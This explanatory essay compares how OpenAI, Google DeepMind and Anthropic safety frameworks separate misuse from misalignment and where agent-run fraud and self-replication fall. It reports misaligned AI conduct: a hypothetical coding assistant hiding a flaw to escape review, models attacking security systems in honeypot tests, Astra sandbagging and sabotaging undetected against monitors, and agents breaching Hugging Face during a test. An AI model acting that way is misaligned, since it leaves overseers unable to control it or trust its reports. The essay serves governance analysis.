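# How Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Separate Misuse from Misalignment, and Where Agent-Run Misuse Campaigns Fall

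## What safety frameworks are and how misuse differs from misalignment

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the most severe harms its models could cause, explains how it will test for the abilities behind those harms, and describes the protections it will add for models found to have them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models currently available. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now in its ninth version. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had such a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the non-profit evaluation group that introduced the idea.

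Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all treat harm that people do with a model separately from harm that a model does of its own accord. This division is easy to apply to a chatbot that answers questions, but harder to apply when a person gives a criminal goal to an AI agent (a model that uses tools and acts over many steps) and the agent does nearly all the work.

### From a threat to a release decision

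Most frameworks rest on what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls if-then commitments. If a model proves to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer takes steps that it described in advance. In the report's example, if a model can give novices meaningful help in making and using chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the developer tightens its security, restricts how people can use the model and monitors that use in real time.

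A commitment like this rests on a threat model, a plausible account of how the harm would come about. It covers who the attacker is, what the attacker lacks and what an AI model could supply. For example, an amateur with no laboratory experience might need someone to explain why a procedure keeps failing. The developer derives a capability threshold from this account. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the threshold is the minimal set of abilities a model would need to bring about the harm.

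Then the developer tests the model. Evaluators give it tasks that stand in for real ones, along with tools and extra computing power, because an attacker would do the same. Tests happen only at intervals, and a model could cross a threshold unnoticed between them, so Google DeepMind also sets an "alert threshold" meant to warn staff before that happens. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff work out how close it is to the main threshold and plan a response, usually safeguards. They attack those safeguards themselves (red-teaming) and estimate how much risk remains. For its most serious thresholds, the company also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. An internal governance body then decides whether to release the model.

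The frameworks are less mechanical than their if-then form suggests. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and it may consider whether a rival's model already offers the same ability with weaker protections. Bengio and colleagues observe that the frameworks typically lack the numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power, and that outsiders have so far done little to check compliance. Still, the commitments led several developers to add safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

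### Misuse, misalignment and autonomy

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misuse from misalignment. The paper is Google DeepMind's research plan for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches skilled people across most mental work. Misuse occurs when a user deliberately has an AI system do harm, against the developer's wishes. For example, a hacker might use a model to attack critical infrastructure.

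Misalignment occurs when the system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding assistant whose training rewarded it for every change that went into the live product, so it learns to pursue deployed changes instead of good code. Once its developers trust it with wider permissions, it slips in a flaw nobody asked for, which lets it deploy more code later without oversight.

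Shah and colleagues count a system as "knowingly" causing harm if the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training, whether or not the system could put that reason into words. If the reason lies outside, in some fact the system never had, they call the harm a mistake. For example, an agent that runs a power grid may burn out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance.

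Misuse and misalignment differ in who intends the harm. Shah and colleagues sort cases this way because stopping a hostile person takes different tools from stopping a hostile model. They acknowledge that some cases fit both categories. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

A model that knowingly carries out a hacker's orders causes harm that its developer did not intend, so under a literal reading of the definition it is misaligned as well as misused. Bengio and colleagues use even looser wording, under which a model can be misaligned with its developers, its users or society as a whole. The user's intention separates the two risks. The risk is misuse when the user wants the harm, and misalignment when neither the user nor the developer does.

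Autonomy, by contrast, is an ability rather than an intention, and autonomy risk is the risk that comes with this ability, whoever set the goal. An autonomous model might work for days without direction, renting servers, writing to strangers and fixing its own errors. A fraudster could start it and leave it to run the fraud. The same ability would let a misaligned model keep going after its developer had lost track of it. OpenAI (2023) made both points in the first version of its framework, saying that autonomy "enables actors to run scaled misuse" and that a model also needs it for self-exfiltration (copying itself out of the developer's systems).

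The autonomy of AI agents is relevant to misuse as well as misalignment. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) traces the risk of "loss of control", in which AI systems escape effective control that is then very hard to regain, to agents' growing autonomy. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system might undermine human control simply because somebody built it or told it to do so.

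Whether a person intended the harm is therefore one question, and who directed the steps is another. Together they give four combinations.

| | A person directs the steps | The agent directs the steps |
|---|---|---|
| **A person intends the harm** | Assisted misuse: a hacker asks a model for help with one step after another and runs the attack personally | Agent-run misuse: a person sets the goal, and AI agents plan and carry out most of the attack |
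| **No person intends the harm** | Bad advice: a cook follows a model's suggestion to use glue so that the cheese sticks to the pizza | Runaway or blundering agent: a coding agent hides a flaw to escape review, or a grid agent overloads a line |

The bottom row includes both mistakes and misalignment because knowing who directs the steps isn't enough to distinguish them. There is also no sharp line between the columns. An attacker who works by hand still delegates something, and a heavily automated operation may pause for a person to approve the next move, so what counts as "most of the attack" will always be a matter of judgement.

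Agent-run misuse is hard to classify because a person intends the harm, as when a hacker consults a chatbot, but the activity logs may look much more like those of a runaway agent. Shah and colleagues anticipated such cases and classified them as misuse, warning that AI able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously would let any motivated attacker operate on a far larger scale. The question for each company's framework is whether it covers these campaigns or omits them, either deliberately or by oversight.

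### Safeguards against people and safeguards against models

Developers who guard against misuse assume that the user may be an adversary. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, but attackers respond with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusals, or split a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent. So developers add safeguards outside the model. Automated classifiers score conversations for likely harm, identity checks limit the riskiest abilities to vetted users, and staff close the accounts of people who break the rules. In a progress report for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) listed refusals, usage policies, usage monitoring and enforcement among its measures. Developers must also guard the model's weights, since anyone who steals them can retrain the model to stop refusing.

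Little of this helps against a misaligned model, because a refusal requires a harmful request and a ban requires an offender with an account. The coding assistant that hides a flaw does so during a legitimate job, perhaps for an engineer at the company that built it. Safeguards against misalignment also have to start earlier, because a misaligned model can do damage inside the company before anyone outside uses it.

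Developers address this danger with alignment training, which is meant to give the model the intended goals to begin with. But supervisors may be unable to judge the work of a model more capable than they are. Shah and colleagues suggest having two copies of the model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge, so that the judge can notice errors they would otherwise have missed.

They also plan for the case where training fails. Engineers then treat the model like an employee who might be a spy. They give it only the permissions its task requires, confine it to an isolated environment and log what it does. A cheap monitor checks the model's output and passes anything suspicious to a more capable, more expensive one.

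The companies' own documents follow the same split. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lists safeguards against malicious users separately from safeguards against a misaligned model. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic pairs its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons with classifiers and access controls. For its threshold on high-stakes sabotage, the company commits to disclosing its models' capabilities and its monitoring practices.

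Reducing one risk does not remove the other, and the two aims may conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that faithfully does what people ask is also more useful to people who ask for terrible things. How much this matters depends on whose wishes the training puts first. A model that ranks the developer's rules above the user's instructions can be well aligned and still refuse harmful requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that alignment is possible in principle without added misuse risk.

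Some safeguards work against both misuse and misalignment. Good security around the weights keeps thieves out and, as Google DeepMind notes, also makes it harder for a model to exfiltrate itself. For cases that mix the two dangers, Shah and colleagues recommend starting with measures against each, but they leave open whether particular combinations need their own measures. That question might matter for agent-run misuse. A monitor that detects break-ins would flag an agent's attack regardless of who ordered it, but one that detects only signs of a model defying its user would miss it, because the agent is doing what its user wants.

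### Autonomous replication and the first frameworks

When the companies wrote their first frameworks, much of the concern about autonomy centred on a model that could keep itself running. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at METR (2023) named this idea "autonomous replication and adaptation" in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They defined it as an AI agent's capacity to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges in the wild. They built four simple agents and tested them on twelve relevant tasks. The agents completed only the easiest ones, but the researchers warned that their tests could not rule out success by the next generation of models.

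Such tests examine parts of the process. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) gives the examples of installing an open-source language model on a rented server and writing a script that restarts an agent whenever its machine reboots. The paper's own test is harder because the AI system has to copy itself onto another machine and run there.

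Self-replication is a concern because a developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but not copies that pay for their own computers elsewhere. OpenAI therefore placed a model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" at its highest risk level, reasoning that people would find it very difficult to control and that it might adapt to their attempts to shut it down. Anthropic's early version of the test also covered exploiting security holes and deceiving people.

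Google DeepMind (2024) set a similar threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware, but classed the danger as misuse. The company reasoned that an operation that funds its own growth would not run short of machines, and would be especially hard to contain if well-equipped criminals were behind it. This is close to a description of agent-run misuse. In the same document, the company mentioned protection against misaligned AI only as possible future work.

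Evidence on AI models' ability to self-replicate has been mixed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two 2025 studies with conflicting results, neither of which showed sustained replication through a realistic series of obstacles. But *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute in which replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Over roughly the same years and into 2026, all three companies stopped using self-replication as a stand-alone trigger for stronger safeguards.

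## OpenAI's scheme and the 2025 reclassification of autonomous replication

OpenAI stopped treating autonomous replication as a trigger in April 2025, when it published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. In the first version, replication marked the highest level of a broader category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI split that category in three, keeping the part about AI research under strict rules and moving the other two, including replication, to a list of abilities it would only study.

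### Model Autonomy in the first framework

OpenAI originally planned a separate category for replication. In an update for the UK AI Safety Summit in late 2023, it said it would track cybersecurity, persuasion, "autonomous replication and adaptation", and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. In the framework it published that December, OpenAI instead put replication under "model autonomy", which also included AI research.

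Each category had four risk levels, from Low to Critical. Staff scored each model with and without its safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was High or lower. OpenAI defined the levels of Model Autonomy as follows.

| Level | What the model can do | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
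| Low | Take single actions when told to | People can easily understand the outcome |
| Medium | Complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, such as renting a cloud server or finishing a paid freelance job; or do well-specified coding tasks on a small practice project | The model can cope moderately well with real-world errors |
| High | Do new, open-ended machine-learning work on a production codebase, as a significant step towards improving itself | AI research speeds up at once, but limited computing power still holds the model back |
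| Critical | Survive and replicate profitably in the wild with minimal instruction; or copy itself out past current security; or do AI research with full autonomy | People would struggle to control the model, or its research could set off an intelligence explosion |

The scale's levels measured different abilities: practical tasks at Medium, machine-learning engineering at High, and both at Critical. OpenAI had introduced the category with a warning about "scaled misuse", but none of the levels measured misuse. A model that could open accounts, rent servers and complete paid jobs for a scammer would have scored Medium, which permitted release. It would have scored higher only once it could do serious AI research or support itself financially.

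The framework addressed misalignment in a single sentence, which Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, quotes in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Before relying on a model with Critical abilities, OpenAI wanted dependable evidence that the model would not start Critical-level tasks "unless explicitly instructed to do so". Stein-Perlman found the sentence frustrating because OpenAI did not explain how anyone could tell whether a model met this condition, or how sure they had to be. Because of the exception for explicit instructions, a model that launched a catastrophic attack on a user's orders would have passed this alignment test, and only the safeguards against misuse could have stopped it.

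### How version 2 divided the category

In the second version, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels, which had never led to any action. A model now reaches the High threshold when its abilities significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold when they could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

OpenAI also created two tiers. Tracked Categories, which have thresholds and required safeguards, are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI Self-improvement. Research Categories, which OpenAI is still studying, include Long-range Autonomy, Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, nuclear and radiological weapons, "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on tests), and undermining safeguards.

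The old Model Autonomy category ended up in several places.

| Part of the 2023 category | Where it went in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Doing AI research | AI Self-improvement, a Tracked Category |
| Surviving and replicating in the wild | Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, a Research Category |
| Acting over many steps without direction | Long-range Autonomy, a Research Category |
| Copying itself out past security | No category of its own, though Cybersecurity covers models that could hack OpenAI's systems |

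To become a Tracked Category, an ability must create a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI says it based partly on a framework by Meta:

1. Plausible: there is a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
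4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that attacker's means using the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

OpenAI said it left out Long-range Autonomy and replication because their threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature", although both could qualify later. It did not say which criteria the two capabilities failed. It was more specific about self-improvement, which it called a plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk with its own tests.

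Replication would probably pass the fourth criterion because, although fraud is old, an operation that staffs and funds itself would be new in scale and cost. Whether it would pass the fifth is more debatable. OpenAI argued in 2023 that people would find a replicating model very hard to control, which suggests that the harm could not be remedied. But the copies would do their damage over weeks or months as they multiplied, and the authorities could seize servers and freeze bank accounts during that time.

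Measurement is a bigger obstacle. The criterion requires tests that track the harm, but passing tests like METR's shows that a model might keep itself running and is little evidence of how many people it would hurt. Severity may be the biggest obstacle, because of how OpenAI defined replication.

### What the definition of replication leaves in

OpenAI defines Autonomous Replication and Adaptation as a model's ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources to maintain and expand its own operations, and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. The definition applies "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". It therefore includes a form of agent-run misuse, such as a criminal telling an agent to spread across rented servers and swindle people, as well as the case people usually associate with replication, in which a runaway model does so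 unprompted.

But the model must do all this "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". An agent that hacks into other people's cloud accounts to host its copies therefore belongs under Cybersecurity. One that helps make a pathogen belongs under biological weapons, and one that makes itself more capable belongs under AI Self-improvement. The exclusion keeps OpenAI from assessing the same danger twice, but it also leaves most of the obvious ways a replicating model could kill thousands of people out of this category.

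The remaining cases are mostly crimes that need no hacking. An agent might open accounts with forged documents, run fake shops, investment schemes and romance scams in dozens of languages, and pay for its servers with the proceeds. It could also blackmail people, launder money or manipulate the price of a thinly traded asset. The illegal acts count together under the definition, so no single crime has to be enormous.

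To meet OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions of dollars", a fraud would have to cause losses of at least about $200 billion, equivalent to $10,000 from each of 20 million victims. A campaign that took $10,000 from each of 100,000 people would be a very serious crime, but its $1 billion total would be only half a percent of that minimum. OpenAI says it deliberately set the threshold high and addresses lesser harms through its other safety work.

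Fraud is left in the definition partly because OpenAI removed persuasion from the second version of the framework. In 2023, persuasion was a tracked risk with its own four levels. At Medium, a model wrote as persuasively as a typical person, which OpenAI thought would make it a significant aid to ordinary scams. At Critical, it could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. OpenAI removed persuasion because it did not fit the new criteria, and did not make it a Research Category either. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

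Large-scale deception is the main content of the replication category because persuasion is no longer on the tracked list. If it were, a fraud that relied on a persuasive model would use a tracked capability and so would also fall outside the replication category, leaving it nearly empty.

The exclusion also causes problems for operations that mix methods, and real criminals have little reason to keep their methods separate. Suppose an agent runs a huge scam and uses some ordinary hacking, such as guessing weak passwords, that falls well short of the High threshold. Read literally, the definition excludes this operation because the agent used a tracked capability. But the model has not reached High in cybersecurity either, so it triggers no safeguards in that category. OpenAI may have meant to exclude only abilities above a threshold, in which case the agent still counts as replicating. It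 is unclear from the framework which reading is correct.

### What the Research label requires

For each Research Category, OpenAI commits to developing the threat model further, improving the science of measurement, and publishing summaries of its findings "where feasible". Staff periodically review each category and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders that oversees the framework. The group then decides whether to recommend a change in practice.

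OpenAI has set no High or Critical thresholds for these abilities and no fixed date for the reviews. Its pledge to publish capability tests for major releases covers only the Tracked Categories. The company has no obligation to test a new model for replication before releasing it.

The framework lists a "potential response" for each Research Category, and for replication that response is to make it a Tracked Category. So if researchers found a model that could survive in the wild and do severe harm, the listed next step would be to amend the framework. The Safety Advisory Group would review the amendment and OpenAI's leadership would decide on it. Replication would have a threshold with safeguards attached only after that, although OpenAI has a fast track for urgent risks.

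Long-range Autonomy comes closer to having consequences. OpenAI defines it as the ability to carry out a long series of actions "without being directed by a human", including tricking people where necessary, that is enough for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. OpenAI does not specify who set the goal, so the definition fits an agent working for a criminal as well as one working for itself.

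Its potential response, however, covers only the second case. If a model reaches High or Critical in any Tracked Category, OpenAI would require a report on safeguards against misalignment but nothing extra on misuse. This is partly reasonable, because models that reach High in biology or cybersecurity already need safeguards against misuse before release. But those safeguards are the same whether the model can only advise a hacker or can carry out the whole attack itself.

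### One list of abilities and two sets of safeguards

OpenAI separates misuse from misalignment when staff work out how a dangerous ability could lead to harm in a particular release, not when it defines its Tracked Categories. The thresholds for those categories describe dangerous things that a model could either help a person do or do by itself. OpenAI describes a malicious user and a misaligned model as two of the main ways that such an ability could lead to harm, and it lists arguments that staff can choose from for each.

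Against a malicious user, OpenAI can argue that people cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, that its monitoring will catch them before the harm grows too large, or that it gives access only to people it trusts. Against a misaligned model, it can argue that the model:

- cannot carry out the harmful task by itself;
- applies human values reliably, even without instructions;
- follows its instructions reliably, and those instructions rule out the harm;
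- works under oversight that would detect and stop the harm; or
- lacks the permissions and connections it would need.

For each plausible route to severe harm, staff must establish one or more arguments from a list. They also choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it must reach.

If a person orders an agent to carry out an attack, reliable obedience does not prevent it, but values that hold up under pressure might lead the model to refuse. OpenAI also lists "subversion by an adversary" under the misaligned model, as one reason a model may do harm autonomously, so the two lists of safeguards overlap more than their names suggest.

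Which menu applies depends on the category. At the High threshold, the requirements are as follows.

| Tracked Category | What a High model can do | Security for the model's weights | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Help a novice with basic training create a known threat | Yes | Before external deployment | None |
| Cybersecurity | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Yes | For external deployment | For large-scale internal deployment |
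| AI Self-improvement | Speed up research as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Yes | None | None |

Cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, and only when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. A model that is good at hacking and can act for long periods without direction might get past the isolation and monitoring that OpenAI uses to control it. The company could then lose its ability to track all other risks. OpenAI lists extending the requirement to other categories only as a "potential" response to Long-range Autonomy.

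The High threshold for cybersecurity includes agent-run attacks, since automating a whole operation means doing it without a person at each step. The Critical threshold describes them more exactly. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI thus made autonomy part of the threshold for hacking, but it has no such threshold for fraud.

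If a model reaches Critical in any of the three Tracked Categories, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level.

### Objections to version 2

In his *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects strongly to moving Long-range Autonomy and replication down a tier. He argues that autonomy was advancing fast and that RepliBench, a set of replication tests published that same week, showed models getting close to being able to replicate. He also thinks OpenAI's method is wrong because it protects against dangers that staff can describe in detail, while a sufficiently capable system may find a way to cause harm that nobody described. The first framework had reserved a place for "unknown unknowns", which the second dropped.

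The best argument for the reclassification is that a threshold only works if staff can tell when a model has crossed it. If the test measures whether a model can rent servers but the danger is mass fraud, staff might stop a harmless model because it passed or trust a dangerous one because it failed. Most of the ways a replicating model could do severe harm also involve hacking, weapons or self-improvement, which OpenAI still tracks. Stein-Perlman, who otherwise criticizes OpenAI, says the Research Categories seem good. He does not miss the "unknown unknowns", which he says never made sense and which OpenAI ignored.

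This reply justifies leaving replication without a threshold for a while, but it is a weaker justification for leaving the research without a deadline. Stein-Perlman himself points out that nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether or when it will measure these abilities, even though Long-range Autonomy may determine whether a model needs safeguards against misalignment.

The two critics disagree about the removal of persuasion. Stein-Perlman thinks it was right, though he worries somewhat about manipulation and deception. Mowshowitz calls it the change he is "definitely not okay with". OpenAI had argued that society as a whole must deal with much of the problem. Mowshowitz accepts this for everyday propaganda but not for a model that can convince almost anyone of anything, because such a model could persuade people not to stop it, and a harm that is reversible in principle might never be reversed.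 His argument is convincing for the old Critical level but weaker for the scams and political messages that models could already write, where platforms, banks and the police can act afterwards.

Mowshowitz and Stein-Perlman both object that the trigger for misalignment safeguards is too narrow. OpenAI writes that several Tracked Categories pose risks if a model acts autonomously, but it requires misalignment safeguards for only one of them. Mowshowitz asks why a model that might be High in biology or self-improvement would be exempt. Stein-Perlman would tentatively add self-improvement to the trigger, at least for use inside the company.

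OpenAI would presumably argue in its defence that High in self-improvement is an early milestone. The company describes it as a sign that acceleration may be starting, and as a deadline for investments it will need by Critical. But one of the two signs of Critical is a pace of progress five times that of 2024, sustained for several months. Mowshowitz calculates that about three generations of models could pass before anyone confirmed it. The other sign, a research agent better than any human scientist, would come earlier, but he considers that far too late as well.

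Stein-Perlman complains more broadly that the framework does not say how much assurance is enough. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard that would fit any level of danger. He particularly doubts that observing a model's behavior can prove it is aligned. A model scheming against its developers could behave well in every test and take a catastrophic action only rarely, after release. He still prefers the new version to the old one, mainly because it takes account of misaligned models inside the company at all.

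He is less worried about misuse of models that OpenAI runs on its own servers. He thinks small-scale misuse will probably happen first, and that the company can withdraw the model once it notices. That is plausible for fraud, which needs time and many victims, but a fast agent attacking many targets at once would leave less time between the first sign of misuse and serious damage.

Mowshowitz also rejects the division between malicious users and misaligned models because it leaves out honest mistakes and dangers that arise among many interacting agents. OpenAI leaves room for such cases by calling these only "two of the main ways" that harm can happen. Its staff could add a third for a particular release, but they would have to find the safeguards for it themselves.

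### From High to Critical

Stein-Perlman had thought the Critical threshold for cybersecurity sounded extremely high. OpenAI's models reached it in less than a year and a half.

In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, OpenAI reported that its models' score on hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. It began planning as though every new model might be High in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for an unreleased model called Astra.

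OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In other trials, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user full control.

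OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. By then, the company had extended its safeguards well beyond what the 2025 framework required for a High model. The framework required protection against misalignment only in large-scale internal use. For Astra, OpenAI said it had to guard against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, and that unauthorised actions were a danger both during development and after public release.

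The safeguards against malicious users start with refusals. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. At launch, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities, and OpenAI planned to give other defenders access later.

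OpenAI relied first on training to prevent misaligned actions. It built "honeypot" tests, which gave a model very hard hacking tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitors that read Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools and stop anything that appears unauthorised.

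If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before the model continues. That review won't stop a user who ordered an attack, so OpenAI has to rely on model refusals and misuse classifiers to catch the attack.

The results also support some of Stein-Perlman's doubts about testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reported that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI stressed that it had mostly seen this behavior when it instructed the model to hide. For misuse, that offers only limited reassurance, because a criminal who got past Astra's refusals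 could give the same instruction.

### Safeguards by stage and the missing revision

Astra's release also tested the framework's rules for Critical models. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It also said it would halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI did slow down. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls, and the large run restarted on August 28. OpenAI arguably met the condition for going on when it specified its Critical safeguards in the September announcement, but it did so in a blog post, after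 the model had reached that level, and without first making the update it had expected to make.

The company attributed the slowdown to Astra's hacking ability and to the July 2026 intrusion, in which OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. The intrusion exposed a limit of the 2025 trigger, because the agents escaped during a research evaluation, which is hardly "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said nobody was monitoring the model because the company had underestimated it.

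OpenAI then promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring together the new safeguards across training and release. The *Financial Times* had just reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices.

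OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18) gives the fullest account so far and arranges safeguards by the stage a model has reached. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists the stages.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
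| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it widely | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI does not yet trust alignment training to prevent harm during research. It cuts frontier training off from the internet and monitors all the models' output. A central control system can stop that output within 35 seconds of an order, whatever program a researcher is running.

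Models that OpenAI deploys internally can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before deploying a model this way, OpenAI tests whether it tries to bypass security restrictions and replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves. OpenAI then installs the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public. After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for signs of cyber misuse, biological misuse, copying of the model and misbehaviour by the model itself. They can combine evidence from several accounts, which should help against an attacker who splits a campaign across accounts.

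A model must now pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. In 2025, OpenAI required misuse safeguards only for outside users and misalignment safeguards only for large-scale use by its own staff. It now applies both kinds of safeguards inside and outside the company, though it still distinguishes a hostile person from a misaligned model.

The investigations that 日本時事新聞 lists do not include fraud, the main crime left in the replication category. OpenAI deals with fraud at a lower level, through usage policies and refusals. In its overview of Astra, OpenAI says that the model, when working as an agent, handles requests to commit fraud more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol.

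OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. In its Frontier Governance Framework from May, which explains how the company complies with new laws, OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". The April 2025 version therefore still applies, and replication is still a Research Category.

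## Google DeepMind's separation of human attackers from misaligned models

OpenAI makes one list of dangerous abilities and then considers how a malicious user or a misaligned model might use them to do harm. Google DeepMind separates malicious users from misaligned models earlier, when it sets its thresholds. Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, released on 17 April 2026, has one part on misuse and another on AI research and misalignment. Each part has its own thresholds and its own rules about when the company must add safeguards, so how a danger is classified can affect when safeguards are required.

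### The two parts of version 3.1

Google DeepMind describes misuse risk as the risk of "threat actors using critical capabilities of deployed or exfiltrated models to cause harm". It recognises three domains of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, in which someone uses a highly manipulative model to cause large-scale harm.

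The other part covers models whose research skills or misaligned tendencies could weaken "society's overall ability to manage AI risks". Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) link the two in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. A model good enough to speed up AI research might act without direction, and its developer would probably use it in making and releasing further models. If it were misaligned, it could tamper with its successors.

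Both parts have Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant but not severe". Google DeepMind gives no figures for "significant" or "severe", whereas OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Area | Critical Capability Level | Tracked Capability Level |
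|---|---|---|
| CBRN (misuse) | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps the same people enough to create a material risk of significant harm |
| Cyber (misuse) | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Harmful manipulation (misuse) | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, adding expected harm on a severe scale | None |
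| AI research | Has made AI progress much faster than in the past; or can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost | None |
| Misalignment | None | Has enough stealth and situational awareness that it might significantly undermine human control |

The misuse levels measure "uplift", the extra harm an attacker could do compared with a world without generative AI. An agent that carries out a whole attack gives its owner more uplift than one that only offers advice, so the cyber level covers agent-run attacks if they are severe enough. It does so even though Google DeepMind writes of models "assisting" with an attack, which suggests a person doing most of the work. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind says it looks at how far a model, built into a larger AI system, could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks. An agent that replaces a team of skilled hackers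 would raise concern on that test because it would make such attacks cheaper.

### What became of self-replication

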